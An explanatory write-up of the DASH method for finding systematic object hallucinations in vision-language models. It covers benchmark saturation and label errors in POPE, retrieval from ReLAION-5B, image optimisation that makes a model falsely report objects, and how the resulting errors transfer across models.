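# DASH: automated search for systematic object hallucinations in vision-language models

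## What object hallucinations are and why earlier tests found few

An object hallucination happens when an AI model that answers questions about pictures reports an object that is not in the picture. For example, PaliGemma, a small model of this kind from Google, answers "yes" to the question "Can you see a leopard in this image?" for many similar photographs of beads that contain no leopard.

*DASH* (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations) describes an automated way to find object hallucinations. Given the name of an object, the pipeline searches billions of web images for groups of similar pictures in which a model reports the object but a separate object detector does not find it. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, of the University of Tübingen, released the paper in March 2025 and presented it that October at ICCV, a major computer vision conference.

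At the time, the usual test for object hallucination suggested that models like PaliGemma rarely hallucinated objects. PaliGemma answered "yes" to about 3% of the test's questions about supposedly absent objects, and nearly half of those apparent errors were doubtful or not errors at all.

### How the models answer, and two ways to be wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and answers in text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and an alignment network that connects them. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and the alignment network converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the question to produce an answer. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, align them using pictures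 with captions, and then fine-tune the result on instructions and answers about images. When a VLM says "yes", an object is in the picture, its answer depends on both the picture and what the language model has learned about which things tend to go together, and this design doesn't guarantee that the picture decides the answer.

Augustin and colleagues ask the model about one object at a time and tell it to answer only yes or no. The model can err by answering "yes" when the object is absent, which is a false-positive hallucination, or "no" when the object is present, which is a missed object. DASH searches for systematic false positives, which recur across a group of similar images. A single wrong answer could be an isolated error, but if the model wrongly reports a leopard in most photographs of a certain kind of bead, it will probably do the same with the next one.

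Two rates keep the errors apart:

- True negative rate (TNR) = correct "no" answers ÷ all questions about absent objects
- True positive rate (TPR) = correct "yes" answers ÷ all questions about present objects

Both are necessary because a model can score perfectly on either one without using the picture. A model that always answers "yes" has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in two of their three question sets. Its accuracy was 50%, because "yes" was the right answer to half the questions. Its F1 score, which combines TPR with the share of "yes" answers that are correct, was a respectable-looking 66.7%.

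### POPE and its 80 objects

Those question sets belong to POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced and which became the standard test. Its predecessor, CHAIR, counted the absent objects that a model mentioned in a caption, but the count depended heavily on the wording of the request. For LLaVA, an early open VLM, the share of mentioned objects that were missing from the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the researchers changed "Generate a short caption of the image" to a request for a brief description. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, and they need no rules for picking object names out of free text.

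POPE takes its pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which human annotators marked 80 classes of everyday objects, such as chairs, cars and apples. Because the annotators were supposed to mark every one of these classes that appeared in a photograph, POPE can treat unmarked objects as absent. The common version uses 500 photographs with six questions each, three about objects in the photograph and three about absent objects.

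The absent objects come from one of three procedures. The "random" version draws them at random from the unmarked classes. The "popular" version uses the unmarked classes most frequent in the whole collection, and the "adversarial" version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph, so a picture of a laptop without a keyboard might prompt a question about a keyboard. Li and colleagues had good reason for this design, because in the four models they analysed, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among MSCOCO's ten most frequent classes. All three versions share the same 1,500 questions about present objects, and each adds its own 1,500 about absent ones, which makes 4,500 negative questions in all.

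This test was hard for models in 2023. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version, and the best of the five models, InstructBLIP, reached only 74% accuracy on the adversarial version. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 newer open-weight models on the same questions. Each version had 1,500 questions about absent objects, and PaliGemma gave 11 false positives on the random version, 49 on the popular and 78 on the adversarial, for an average true negative rate (TNR) of 96.9%.

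The DASH paper calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too near the ceiling to distinguish models. This seems right for PaliGemma but less true of the 17 models as a whole. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, for example, still gave 506 false positives on the adversarial version.

### How many of the errors were real

With so few errors left, labeling mistakes start to matter. Augustin and colleagues checked the photographs for PaliGemma's false positives, which they count as 137 of the 4,500 negative questions (the RePOPE tables add up to 138). In 35 of the 137, the label was wrong because the object was in the picture. Another 31 were ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear hallucinations, or about 1.6% of the negative questions.

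The 35 out of 137 is the label error rate only among questions where a fairly accurate model disagreed with POPE's label. We would expect bad labels to be more common there than in POPE as a whole. The rate across the whole test comes from RePOPE, for which Neuhaus and Hein relabelled all 500 photographs, with two people agreeing on each answer.

| POPE questions | Number | Wrong label | Ambiguous |
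|---|---|---|---|
| Object present (shared by all versions) | 1,500 | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Object absent, random | 1,500 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Object absent, popular | 1,500 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Object absent, adversarial | 1,500 | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Of the 4,500 negative questions, 1.7% had a wrong label and 4.3% were ambiguous. The wrong labels were typically cases where annotators had overlooked something small, like a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Labels for the positive questions were much worse, often because annotators had mistaken a similar thing for the object itself, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. The ambiguous cases depend on how the object is defined, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear", and RePOPE excludes them.

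The corrections raise PaliGemma's TPR from 77.3% to 86.7%, because many of the objects it had supposedly missed were absent or ambiguous. They also raise its false positives slightly, from an average of 46 per version to 53. For example, once the scooter counts as "not a motorcycle", a model that answered "yes" to it has made a new error. The figure of 71 therefore covers only the questions that POPE originally marked as negative. With the full relabelling, PaliGemma's false-positive rate is about 3.4%, which is still low.

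Better labels change the models' rankings more than their rates. By average F1 score, InternVL2.5-26B falls from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B climbs from third to first. Neuhaus and Hein say that better labels do little to reduce saturation, since many models exceed 90% on both TPR and TNR. They recommend using other benchmarks alongside POPE, including DASH-B, which has the same yes-or-no format but harder negative images.

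### What 500 photographs leave out

The DASH results strongly suggest that a low error rate on POPE reflects a lack of pictures that trigger false positives, rather than the rarity of false positives. PaliGemma falsely detects an apple in photographs of colourful wellington boots, and a sausage in photographs of baobab trees. Apples are among MSCOCO's 80 classes, so POPE can include questions about them, but only for its own 500 photographs. In its two harder versions, absent objects are selected by how common they are or by what they usually appear with. A test designer trying to provoke a false "apple" would probably choose pictures of other fruit or a kitchen, not boots.

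Even a labelled collection of 1.7 million images can miss particular errors that DASH finds. Augustin and colleagues took a dozen examples of DASH's finds and looked up the most similar images in two larger labelled collections, MSCOCO (80,000 training images) and Objects365 (1.7 million images). PaliGemma correctly answered "no" for all of these nearest matches. A dozen hand-picked cases cannot show that the larger collections contain no systematic errors.

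POPE is still in use. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on about 160,000 yes-or-no pairs from MSCOCO's 80 classes, testing it on POPE's popular version, and presents the higher accuracy as a reduction in hallucinations. The model may well hallucinate less for those 80 classes in similar photographs, but the score doesn't measure hallucinations of other objects, such as boots.

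### Searching billions of images by similarity

To look further afield one needs a much larger pool of pictures and a way to search it without labels. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, supplies the second. It converts images and texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that one can treat as arrows in a shared space. Training pulls the embedding of a picture towards the embedding of a text that describes it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for embeddings u and v is

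cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since texts and images share one space, a search can start from either. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a search for "an armchair that looks like an apple", whose top result is a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair". The search didn't require anyone to label the picture as an armchair or an apple.

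DASH searches LAION-5B for images. To build this dataset, Schuhmann and colleagues collected web links to images, along with the alternative text that websites attach to them, and used CLIP to remove pairs whose text and image did not match. English pairs needed a cosine similarity of only 0.28, but the filtering still removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. That left 5.85 billion pairs, while MSCOCO has about 330,000 images.

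Comparing a query with each of these embeddings would be too slow. *RAFIC* (2023), a paper on classifying images from a handful of examples, uses FAISS, a search library that gains speed by finding approximate rather than exact nearest neighbours. A search can also return fewer usable pictures than requested. *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023) describes a search for satellite images that requested 100 neighbours for each of 3,456 example pictures. Removing duplicates, dead links and images that were too small left 28,572 neighbours, with none for a quarter of the examples.

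DASH searches ReLAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the original dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) checked the dataset against lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, along with a much larger number of other suspect entries. It released the new version in August 2024 with 5,526,641,167 pairs. No new links were added, so they all date from September 2022 or earlier.

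### From classifiers to vision-language models

The Tübingen group had studied this kind of error for some years, at first in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. They called an image feature harmful if it could make a classifier predict a class when the object itwas absent. For example, classifiers labelled a bird feeder without a bird "hummingbird" and graffiti "freight car". The feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, which is presumably how the association arose. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a classifier that relies on the feeder still labels a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder correctly. So the group built a dataset, Spurious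 ImageNet, with 75 real images for each of 100 such features, none of which shows the class object.

Finding those features still required a person to inspect candidates for every ImageNet class. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, replaced much of that inspection with image generation. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator until it produced a realistic picture to which one classifier gave a high probability for a class and another gave a low one. They wanted to find "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody would think to describe in words. The method showed that a classifier built from CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and stone bridges "steel arch bridge". They then wrote text queries by hand, retrieved real photographs of the same scenes from LAION-5B, and got the same errors. DASH automates this search for real photographs and applies it to VLMs,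 which can be asked about any object that has a name.

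## Running the search, from an object's name to clusters of images

DASH needs only an object's name and a source model, the VLM under test. A language model first describes scenes that might fool the VLM. The pipeline then searches ReLAION-5B for real photographs that match these descriptions or images made from them. It keeps the photographs in which the VLM wrongly reports the object, looks for more like them, and groups the results into clusters. Augustin and colleagues ran this search for 380 objects, taking the names from four labelled image collections without using the images.

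### Describing scenes without the object

Llama 3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, writes 50 short descriptions for each object. Its instructions are to describe scenes with "spurious features", things that often appear alongside the object and could lead a vision-language model to report it when it is absent. For "hummingbird", one of the approved examples is a bird feeder hanging in a garden.

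The descriptions must not mention the object or any of its parts, because a search for "handlebar", for instance, would mostly return photographs of real bicycles. The instructions also rule out text containing the object's name, such as a sign with the word "hummingbird" on it.

Llama's first list sometimes breaks these rules or contains repeats, so the pipeline prompts Llama to check the list and write 50 corrected descriptions. The rules are easy to break. For "firetruck", the instructions forbid the words "fire" and "truck" but include "A fire station with bright red doors" as an approved example.

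DASH-LLM uses the 50 corrected descriptions directly as search texts. For "fireboat", a description of a water cannon spraying a crowd led to a cluster of 93 images in which PaliGemma reported a fireboat.

This method has two weaknesses. The descriptions are the same for every VLM, so they reflect Llama's associations with the object and may miss those of the VLM being tested. Even when a description covers a scene that would make the VLM hallucinate the object, the CLIP search may not return matching photographs.

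### Optimising an image to fool the model

DASH-OPT starts from the same 50 descriptions, but turns each one into an image and adjusts that image until the source model wrongly reports the object. It then uses the adjusted image as the search query.

The images come from a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from pictures. Such models usually generate a picture by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many steps, guided by a text. DASH-OPT uses a version of Stable Diffusion XL that other researchers had trained to do this in a single step. This saves a lot of computation, because the optimisation has to calculate how each input affects the final picture, and with many steps it would have to trace that effect back through all of them.

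The random noise and two numerical encodings of the text determine the picture. DASH-OPT adjusts all three, but it changes the noise more slowly and keeps it close to ordinary random noise.

The pipeline also checks that the object itself is not in the picture, using OWLv2, an object detector that accepts any object name. OWLv2 returns boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 that the box contains the object. DASH treats the highest confidence as the probability that the object is present.

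The optimisation looks for inputs that minimise this loss:

L = −log p_VLM("Yes") − log(1 − p_det(object))

Here p_VLM("Yes") is the probability that the source model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and p_det(object) is the detector's probability for the object. The first term is large when p_VLM("Yes") is small and falls to 0 as p_VLM("Yes") approaches 1.

With the first term alone, the easiest solution would be to draw the object. The second term prevents this. Suppose the generator drew a real leopard, the source model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99, and the detector's confidence was 0.9. The first term would be only 0.01, but the second would be 2.3. The second term alone would not be enough either, since any picture without a leopard would satisfy it, including those the VLM gets right.

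Like the Tübingen group's earlier *DiG-IN*, DASH-OPT adjusts the inputs of the diffusion model rather than the pixels of the image. The result has to be an image the diffusion model can generate, so it usually looks like a plausible scene. Adjusting the pixels directly would be simpler, but it typically produces adversarial images, in which small changes flip the vision-language model's answer without changing what the picture shows. Such an image would be a poor query because ordinary photographs don't contain those changes.

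### Two optimisation runs

Augustin and colleagues run the optimisation for 25 steps with Adam, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the inputs to lower the loss. The step size rises to 0.1 over the first three steps, though the example command in their code repository uses 0.15. They count any detector confidence below 0.05 as zero in the loss.

The paper shows two runs against PaliGemma at every fifth step. The detector's confidence is 0.00 at each of these steps, so the loss depends only on the probability of "Yes":

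| Step | Leopard: p("Yes") | Leopard: loss | Bathtub: p("Yes") | Bathtub: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 2.81 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The leopard run began with the description "A close-up of a rock's cracks and fissures." Little changed for ten steps, then the probability of "Yes" jumped from 0.06 to 0.75 within five. The final picture showed beads, which the description had not mentioned. Augustin and colleagues suggest a possible link, since some beads have a leopard pattern and are called "leopard beads". But the photographs DASH later retrieved show a different kind of bead, so this explanation is only a guess.

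DASH-OPT keeps the image with the lowest loss from the whole run, because the last image is not always the best. For example, the bathtub run turned an image of a shelf of scented lotions into one of a person shopping for bath bombs, and its loss was lower at step 20 than at step 25, the last step.

DASH uses the generated image only as a query and never counts it as a result. If the VLM's mistake depends on some oddity of the image generator, the VLM should correctly answer "no" for the photographs retrieved in the next stage, and the pipeline will discard them.

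### From queries to clusters

The next stage, exploration, retrieves the 20 closest images in ReLAION-5B for each of the 50 queries, or 1,000 images per object. The pipeline removes every image where the detector's confidence is above 0.1. It then asks the source model the question about each remaining image and keeps those where the model answers "yes".

A threshold of 0.1 is very low for a detector, and it discards many usable images that don't contain the object. DASH uses it to keep out images that do. Even so, in a human check of images found for PaliGemma, about 5% contained the object.

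Exploration produces a varied set of mistakes, but each could be a one-off. The exploitation stage uses every successful photograph as a new query and retrieves 50 images similar to each. Even DASH-LLM searches with images here. If all 1,000 photographs had succeeded, this would give up to 50,000 candidates for one object.

By one estimate, up to 30% of LAION's images are duplicates, and many others differ only in size or cropping. Fifty copies of one photograph would look like a systematic error when the model had made a single mistake. DASH therefore compares the images using DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of visual similarity. It removes near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.9 and replaces them with images from further down the list of neighbours. The remaining images go through the same detector and VLM checks as before.

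Different queries often lead to the same kind of picture, so the last stage merges overlapping groups. All the successful images retrieved from one exploration photograph form a starting group. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their images, and stops when that distance exceeds 0.6. The main text describes these as CLIP distances, but the appendix corrects this to DreamSim distances. Anyone rebuilding the pipeline should use DreamSim, because a threshold of 0.6 would produce different clusters with CLIP.

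A cluster contains only images that the source model got wrong, so its size shows that the error recurs but not how often. A cluster of 40 images could result from testing 45 similar photographs or 400.

### Computing cost and availability

Optimising one image takes about 50 seconds for PaliGemma and about a minute for the LLaVA-NeXT models on an Nvidia A100 GPU. With 50 queries per object, PaliGemma needs about 42 minutes for each object, or about 264 GPU-hours for all 380. Each LLaVA-NeXT model needs about 317 GPU-hours, so the three source models together need roughly 900. These figures exclude retrieval and running the detector and the VLM on the retrieved images. DASH-LLM skips the optimisation, but it found fewer images for every source model.

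DASH-OPT can also run out of memory. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, tried to reproduce DASH but could not fit DASH-OPT for a LLaVA model on GPUs with 80GB of memory. The example command in the DASH repository puts the diffusion model on a second GPU, which would probably help.

The DASH project page links to the pipeline's code and to the web addresses of the images it found. In a copy of the repository from January 2026, Augustin and colleagues wrote that the ReLAION search index was not yet public and that they were working on a way to publish it. Without the index, other researchers can write queries, optimise images and study the images DASH found, but they would have to compute CLIP embeddings for billions of images themselves to repeat the full search.

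Yazdan Parast and colleagues found this impractical and instead searched 118,000 MSCOCO images for ten objects. With Qwen2.5-VL as the source model, DASH-LLM found 57 images and DASH-OPT found 42. With a LLaVA model, DASH-LLM found 153. More than half of these 252 images were for one object, "bottle". The results suggest that DASH depends heavily on a very large pool of images, although this was not a fair trial of a method designed to search billions, and the source models were mostly different too.

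### The reverse search

The same pipeline can look for missed objects instead of false positives. Augustin and colleagues tried this on a small scale with DASH-LLM and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna. They asked for descriptions of busy, realistic scenes that include the object without making it the focus, such as a kitchen counter with the object behind a jar of spices. They then kept images in which the detector found the object with high confidence but the VLM answered that it was absent. The search found clusters for objects such as a durian and a cello.

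The detector performed worse in the reverse search, and the DASH paper recommends replacing it before anyone runs a larger experiment. A likely reason is that false detections have a different effect there. In the normal search, a detector that wrongly reports a cello only makes the pipeline discard a usable image. In the reverse search, the same mistake makes the VLM's correct "no" look like an error, so the pipeline wrongly keeps the image as a find. Raising the threshold helps only if the detector is rarely wrong when it is confident.

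DASH also describes a web-scale search as less necessary here, because far fewer images contain a given object than lack it, and existing labelled collections can already test whether a model misses objects.

### Other ways to search for failures

DASH returns groups of real photographs but doesn't identify what in them causes the mistake. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts from named possible causes. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 objects or background elements that often accompany the target object, and OWLv2 ranks existing images by how confidently it detects each one. SpurLens then compares the VLM's "yes" rate on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images and picks the cue with the largest gap. For LLaVA and the target "bird", the strongest cue was a feeder.

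SpurLens therefore has a comparison group, which DASH clusters lack. On MSCOCO images without the target object, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate averaged 11.2% when the strongest cue was present and 1.4% when it was absent. Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026, had rates of 6.8% and 0.3%. Picking the largest of many gaps will exaggerate the effect somewhat, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that chance alone did not explain the gaps.

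The method also works for missed objects. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the objects with the cue present and 67.6% without it. The method's main limitation is that GPT-4 has to propose the cue and the detector has to find it. GPT-4 would be unlikely to connect leopards with beads, for example.

GHOST, like DASH-OPT, optimises images to fool a particular VLM, but the generated images are its final product. It starts from a photograph without the target object and adjusts the photograph's CLIP embedding. A small network converts this embedding into input for the VLM's language model, so GHOST can measure the probability of "Yes" without generating an image at every step. Two penalties keep the embedding close to the original photograph and away from descriptions of the object. After the optimisation, a diffusion model generates an image from the embedding, and GHOST discards the image if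 OWLv2 detects the object in it. In one example, GHOST altered the stem of a banana to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models then reported a knife.

This takes about 7 to 10 seconds per image, compared with 50 to 60 seconds for DASH-OPT. With Qwen2.5-VL, GHOST succeeded for 2,816 of 9,423 starting photographs, or 29.9%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare this with a 0.1% success rate for DASH on MSCOCO, but the two rates are not comparable because the DASH rate was calculated by dividing the number of images it found by all 118,000 images in the pool, most of which a DASH search would never retrieve.

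The more important difference is that GHOST's images are synthetic, and some of the edits make the picture ambiguous even to people. People shown the Qwen2.5-VL images said they could see the object in 13.7% of their responses. GHOST is a good choice for quickly producing many difficult images for a particular model, but finding out whether a model fails on photographs that already exist on the web requires a search like DASH.

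Two methods from 2026 keep the images fixed and search for difficult questions instead. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train one VLM to question another about MSCOCO photographs. The questioner earns a reward when its question is valid, differs from earlier ones and gets a wrong answer, with a third model as the judge. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B answering, training the questioner raised the share of valid questions answered wrongly from 32.2% to 47.6%.

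The reward for variety was essential because without it, the questioner kept reusing a few templates such as "How many...", even though the failure rate rose to 66.7%. DASH also risks finding the same weakness repeatedly. To limit this, it uses 50 different starting descriptions and removes duplicates.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a question generator over repeated rounds to favor questions that the target model gets wrong. After four rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the generated questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. Further training made the questions harder for that model but no harder, and sometimes easier, for other models.

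These methods cover counting, spatial relations and hypothetical questions, which DASH's single question about presence cannot test, but they can only find failures that can occur on the chosen MSCOCO photographs. Xu and colleagues also found that models tend to answer "yes" too often to some yes-or-no questions, even when the image contradicts that answer. This tendency may contribute to the false positives that DASH collects.

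## Judging the finds: scale, errors and transfer to other models

With three source models and two variants, Augustin and colleagues ran six searches over the same 380 objects:

| Source model | Variant | Images | Clusters | Clusters per object | Images per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | DASH-LLM | 99,300 | 1,892 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| PaliGemma | DASH-OPT | 221,700 | 3,895 | 10.3 | 56.9 |
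| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | DASH-LLM | 162,400 | 3,632 | 9.6 | 44.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | DASH-OPT | 252,000 | 4,632 | 12.2 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | DASH-LLM | 78,500 | 2,001 | 5.3 | 39.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | DASH-OPT | 133,800 | 3,229 | 8.5 | 41.5 |

The rows add up to 19,281 clusters and about 948,000 images, slightly below the paper's "more than 950k". The same photograph can appear in several searches, so the number of unique images is probably smaller.

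DASH-OPT found more images than DASH-LLM for every source model, with the biggest gain for PaliGemma (2.2 times as many). For the object "dam", DASH-LLM found 84 images in 4 clusters, and DASH-OPT found 186 in 10. The DASH-OPT images are also further from the original text descriptions, as measured by CLIP. This suggests that the optimisation reaches scenes Llama did not describe.

The number of images found varies widely between objects. For PaliGemma, DASH-OPT found 5,079 images for "ptarmigan", a mountain bird, compared with an average of about 580 per object. For LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, DASH-LLM found 78,500 images across 380 objects, and 3,028 of them, nearly 4%, were for "Baumkuchen", a German layered cake.

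### What might cause the errors

Many clusters have an obvious connection to the object, and others have none. The table sorts some examples by the most plausible link:

| Possible link | Object in the question | What the photographs show | Images | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scene | Fireboat | Water cannons | 93 | PaliGemma |
| Shared scene | Band Aid | Injured wrists | 326 | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral |
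| Shared name | Ptarmigan | Mountainsides | 190 | PaliGemma |
| Shared name | Beehive | Portraits, mostly of women | 129 | LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna |
| Colour or shape | Strawberry | Festive wreaths | 90 | LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna |
| Colour or shape | Puck | Stacked oranges and other round things | 74 | PaliGemma |
| None visible | Leopard | Beads | 276 | PaliGemma |
| None visible | Agama (a lizard) | Wild cats | 237 | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral |

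These links are conjecture. Augustin and colleagues proposed most of them after looking at the clusters and did not test them. For example, "beehive" is also a hairstyle, which could explain the portraits, but nobody checked whether the model answers "no" for women with other hairstyles.

The ptarmigan cluster shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. The DASH paper gives two: mountains are the bird's natural habitat, and several American mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak. Augustin and colleagues looked up several of the photographs and found that they showed mountains with unrelated names. So the model isn't simply recognising Ptarmigan Peak, but captions naming those peaks could still have taught it to associate the word with mountains in general. One could test this by asking the model about other alpine animals in the same photographs. If it also reported marmots, the name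 would be a less likely explanation.

The kind of search also affects which causes turn up. DASH-LLM mostly finds shared scenes because it prompts Llama for things that often accompany the object. Most clusters linked to the object by colour or shape, or with no visible link to it, come from DASH-OPT. We therefore can't infer how common each cause is in the models from its share of DASH's finds.

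Shared scenes are the explanation with the best experimental support. Hosseini and colleagues found that among images with no fire hydrant, Llama 3.2 reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. But this compares different photographs, which could differ in other ways.

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of 757 MSCOCO photographs with something that rarely appears in such a scene. They then asked about absent objects that often accompany the one they had removed. If they had replaced a keyboard, for instance, they might have asked about a computer mouse.

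The effect of the replacement varied a lot between models. Kimi-VL's rate of false "yes" answers fell from 24.8% to 14.6%, and InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 27.6% to 20.5%. For LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama language model, a close relative of two of DASH's source models, the rate fell only from 18.9% to 17.8%. So companion objects do cause some false positives, but most of the errors remained. The rest of the scene was still there, which may explain some of the remaining errors, and the editing could have introduced artifacts.

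Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *DO-Bench* to separate the causes of object hallucination, but their test doesn't distinguish between the links in the table. They generated 124 scenes, removed an expected object from each, and asked about the missing object, first neutrally and then after hints of growing certainty, from "I suspect" to "I am certain". Since the picture stays the same, any change in the answers is due to the text. However, every missing object suits its scene, so there is no comparison with scenes that don't suggest it. The test also doesn't vary names, colours or shapes.

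DO-Bench shows large differences between models. Its precision and recall figures imply that LLaVA-v1.5-7B falsely reported the missing object in about 62% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in about 2%. Newer models also resist hints better. On a 0–100 scale covering both present and absent objects, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 22, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2, 81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91 for Gemini 3 Flash.

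### Rare objects

Augustin and colleagues also examined whether the models make more errors about unfamiliar objects. They sorted the objects in OpenImages, a labelled collection of 9 million images, by how often each appears, and chose four groups of 25, ranging from the most to the least common. Some objects in the least common group had no examples.

The searches found the most images for the rarest objects (an average of 506 per object for PaliGemma) and far fewer for objects with tens of thousands of examples. DASH-OPT's advantage over DASH-LLM was largest for the common objects, where errors are harder to find.

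A lack of practice is a natural explanation for PaliGemma, whose training included a similar question about OpenImages pictures. The LLaVA-NeXT models show the same pattern, although they did not train on OpenImages. Augustin and colleagues suggest that objects rare in OpenImages may also be rare in other large datasets, including the one used to train LLaVA-NeXT's CLIP encoder.

The detector could also contribute to the higher counts for rare objects. If OWLv2 was trained on few images of an object, it may assign low confidence to every image, including those that show the object or a lookalike. The filter would then discard fewer images, so the search would return more of them even if the VLM were no more likely to hallucinate rare objects. A human check of the rare group alone would help to show whether this happens.

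### How often the detector was wrong

To measure OWLv2's errors, Augustin and colleagues looked at 10 random images for each of the 380 objects, all from the DASH-OPT search with PaliGemma. The object was visible in 5.2% of the images and 7.8% were ambiguous, which leaves 87% as clear hallucinations.

In POPE, the object was actually present in 26% of the cases counted as PaliGemma's errors. This is the fair figure to compare with DASH's rate of labeling errors, because DASH also keeps only images for which the VLM said "yes". By that comparison, DASH's automatic labels are quite good.

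Most objects had no detector errors in the sample. The errors came mainly from a few classes where OWLv2 fails repeatedly:

- It did not count trucks or vans as cars.
- It missed mountain bikes that were very small in the picture.
- It missed plush and cartoon mice, and coloured eggs.
- It missed some pots and faucets that were clearly visible.

Users of the images could remove much of the error by checking or dropping these classes. The ambiguous cases are harder to fix, because many depend on the meaning of the word. In one of the source collections "glasses" means eyewear, but many of the retrieved pictures show drinking glasses. Other cases are ambiguous because the picture doesn't show enough detail, as in an aerial view where a barn looks like any other building.

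The 5.2% figure is an average over objects, not images. The check included 10 images for "ptarmigan", which had 5,079, and also 10 for objects with far fewer. The error rate across all 221,700 images could therefore be higher or lower, and nobody has published a similar check for the other five searches. Hosseini and colleagues tested OWLv2 on a different task, detecting objects that may cause hallucinations, such as a bird feeder. People agreed with the detector on 93% of a sample from MSCOCO and 90% of one from ImageNet, but these were the images it had scored highest or lowest, so they were probably easier than DASH's.

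### Changing the question

DASH selects images with a single question, "Can you see a ... in this image?", and some errors might depend on that exact wording. Augustin and colleagues repeated the test with 11 other wordings. The table gives the share of DASH-OPT images that still drew a "yes" from the model that produced them:

| Wording | PaliGemma | LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
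| Can a ... be seen in the image? | 87.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Does this image contain a ...? | 80.1% | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Is there a ... in this image? | 64.3% | 77.1% | 82.8% |
| Is ... visible in the image? | 38.5% | 78.2% | 65.5% |
| Is ... in the image? | 27.8% | 87.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 69.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% |

Rewording the question inevitably lowers the error rate somewhat, because images were included only if the model answered "yes" to the original wording. Even so, most of the errors persist under most of the rewordings.

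With the last wording, however, PaliGemma answered "yes" for only 27.8% of the DASH-OPT images and 34.8% of the DASH-LLM images. Its training used this wording for questions about objects in OpenImages. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna did not improve with this wording, so it isn't easier in general.

PaliGemma can therefore give the right answer for many of these photographs, but whether it does depends on the phrasing. The training may have taught it to use the image better when answering this question, or may only have made it less likely to answer "yes" to it. To tell these apart, we would also need to know how often, under each wording, PaliGemma recognises objects that are present. In either case, the benefit didn't carry over to "Can a ... be seen in the image?", which means the same thing.

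### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Augustin and colleagues showed the images to seven VLMs that had played no part in the search, and to the source models themselves. The transfer rate is the share of images found with one source model that also draw a "yes" from another model. These are average rates for six of the models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Language model | Vision encoder | Average transfer rate |
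|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP | Vicuna 7B | CLIP | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | Vicuna 7B | CLIP | 56% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | Vicuna 7B | SigLIP | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2 7B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Qwen2 72B | Its own | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | 11% |

The errors aren't unique to the source models. Qwen2-VL-72B was one of the best open-weight models when the paper came out, and it still answered "yes" for nearly one in five of the images. But error rates vary widely between models, and it would be useful to know which part of a model causes the variation.

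The two Qwen2-VL models share a vision encoder, but the larger one's language model is about ten times the size. Their rates are almost the same, so the larger language model did not help much here.

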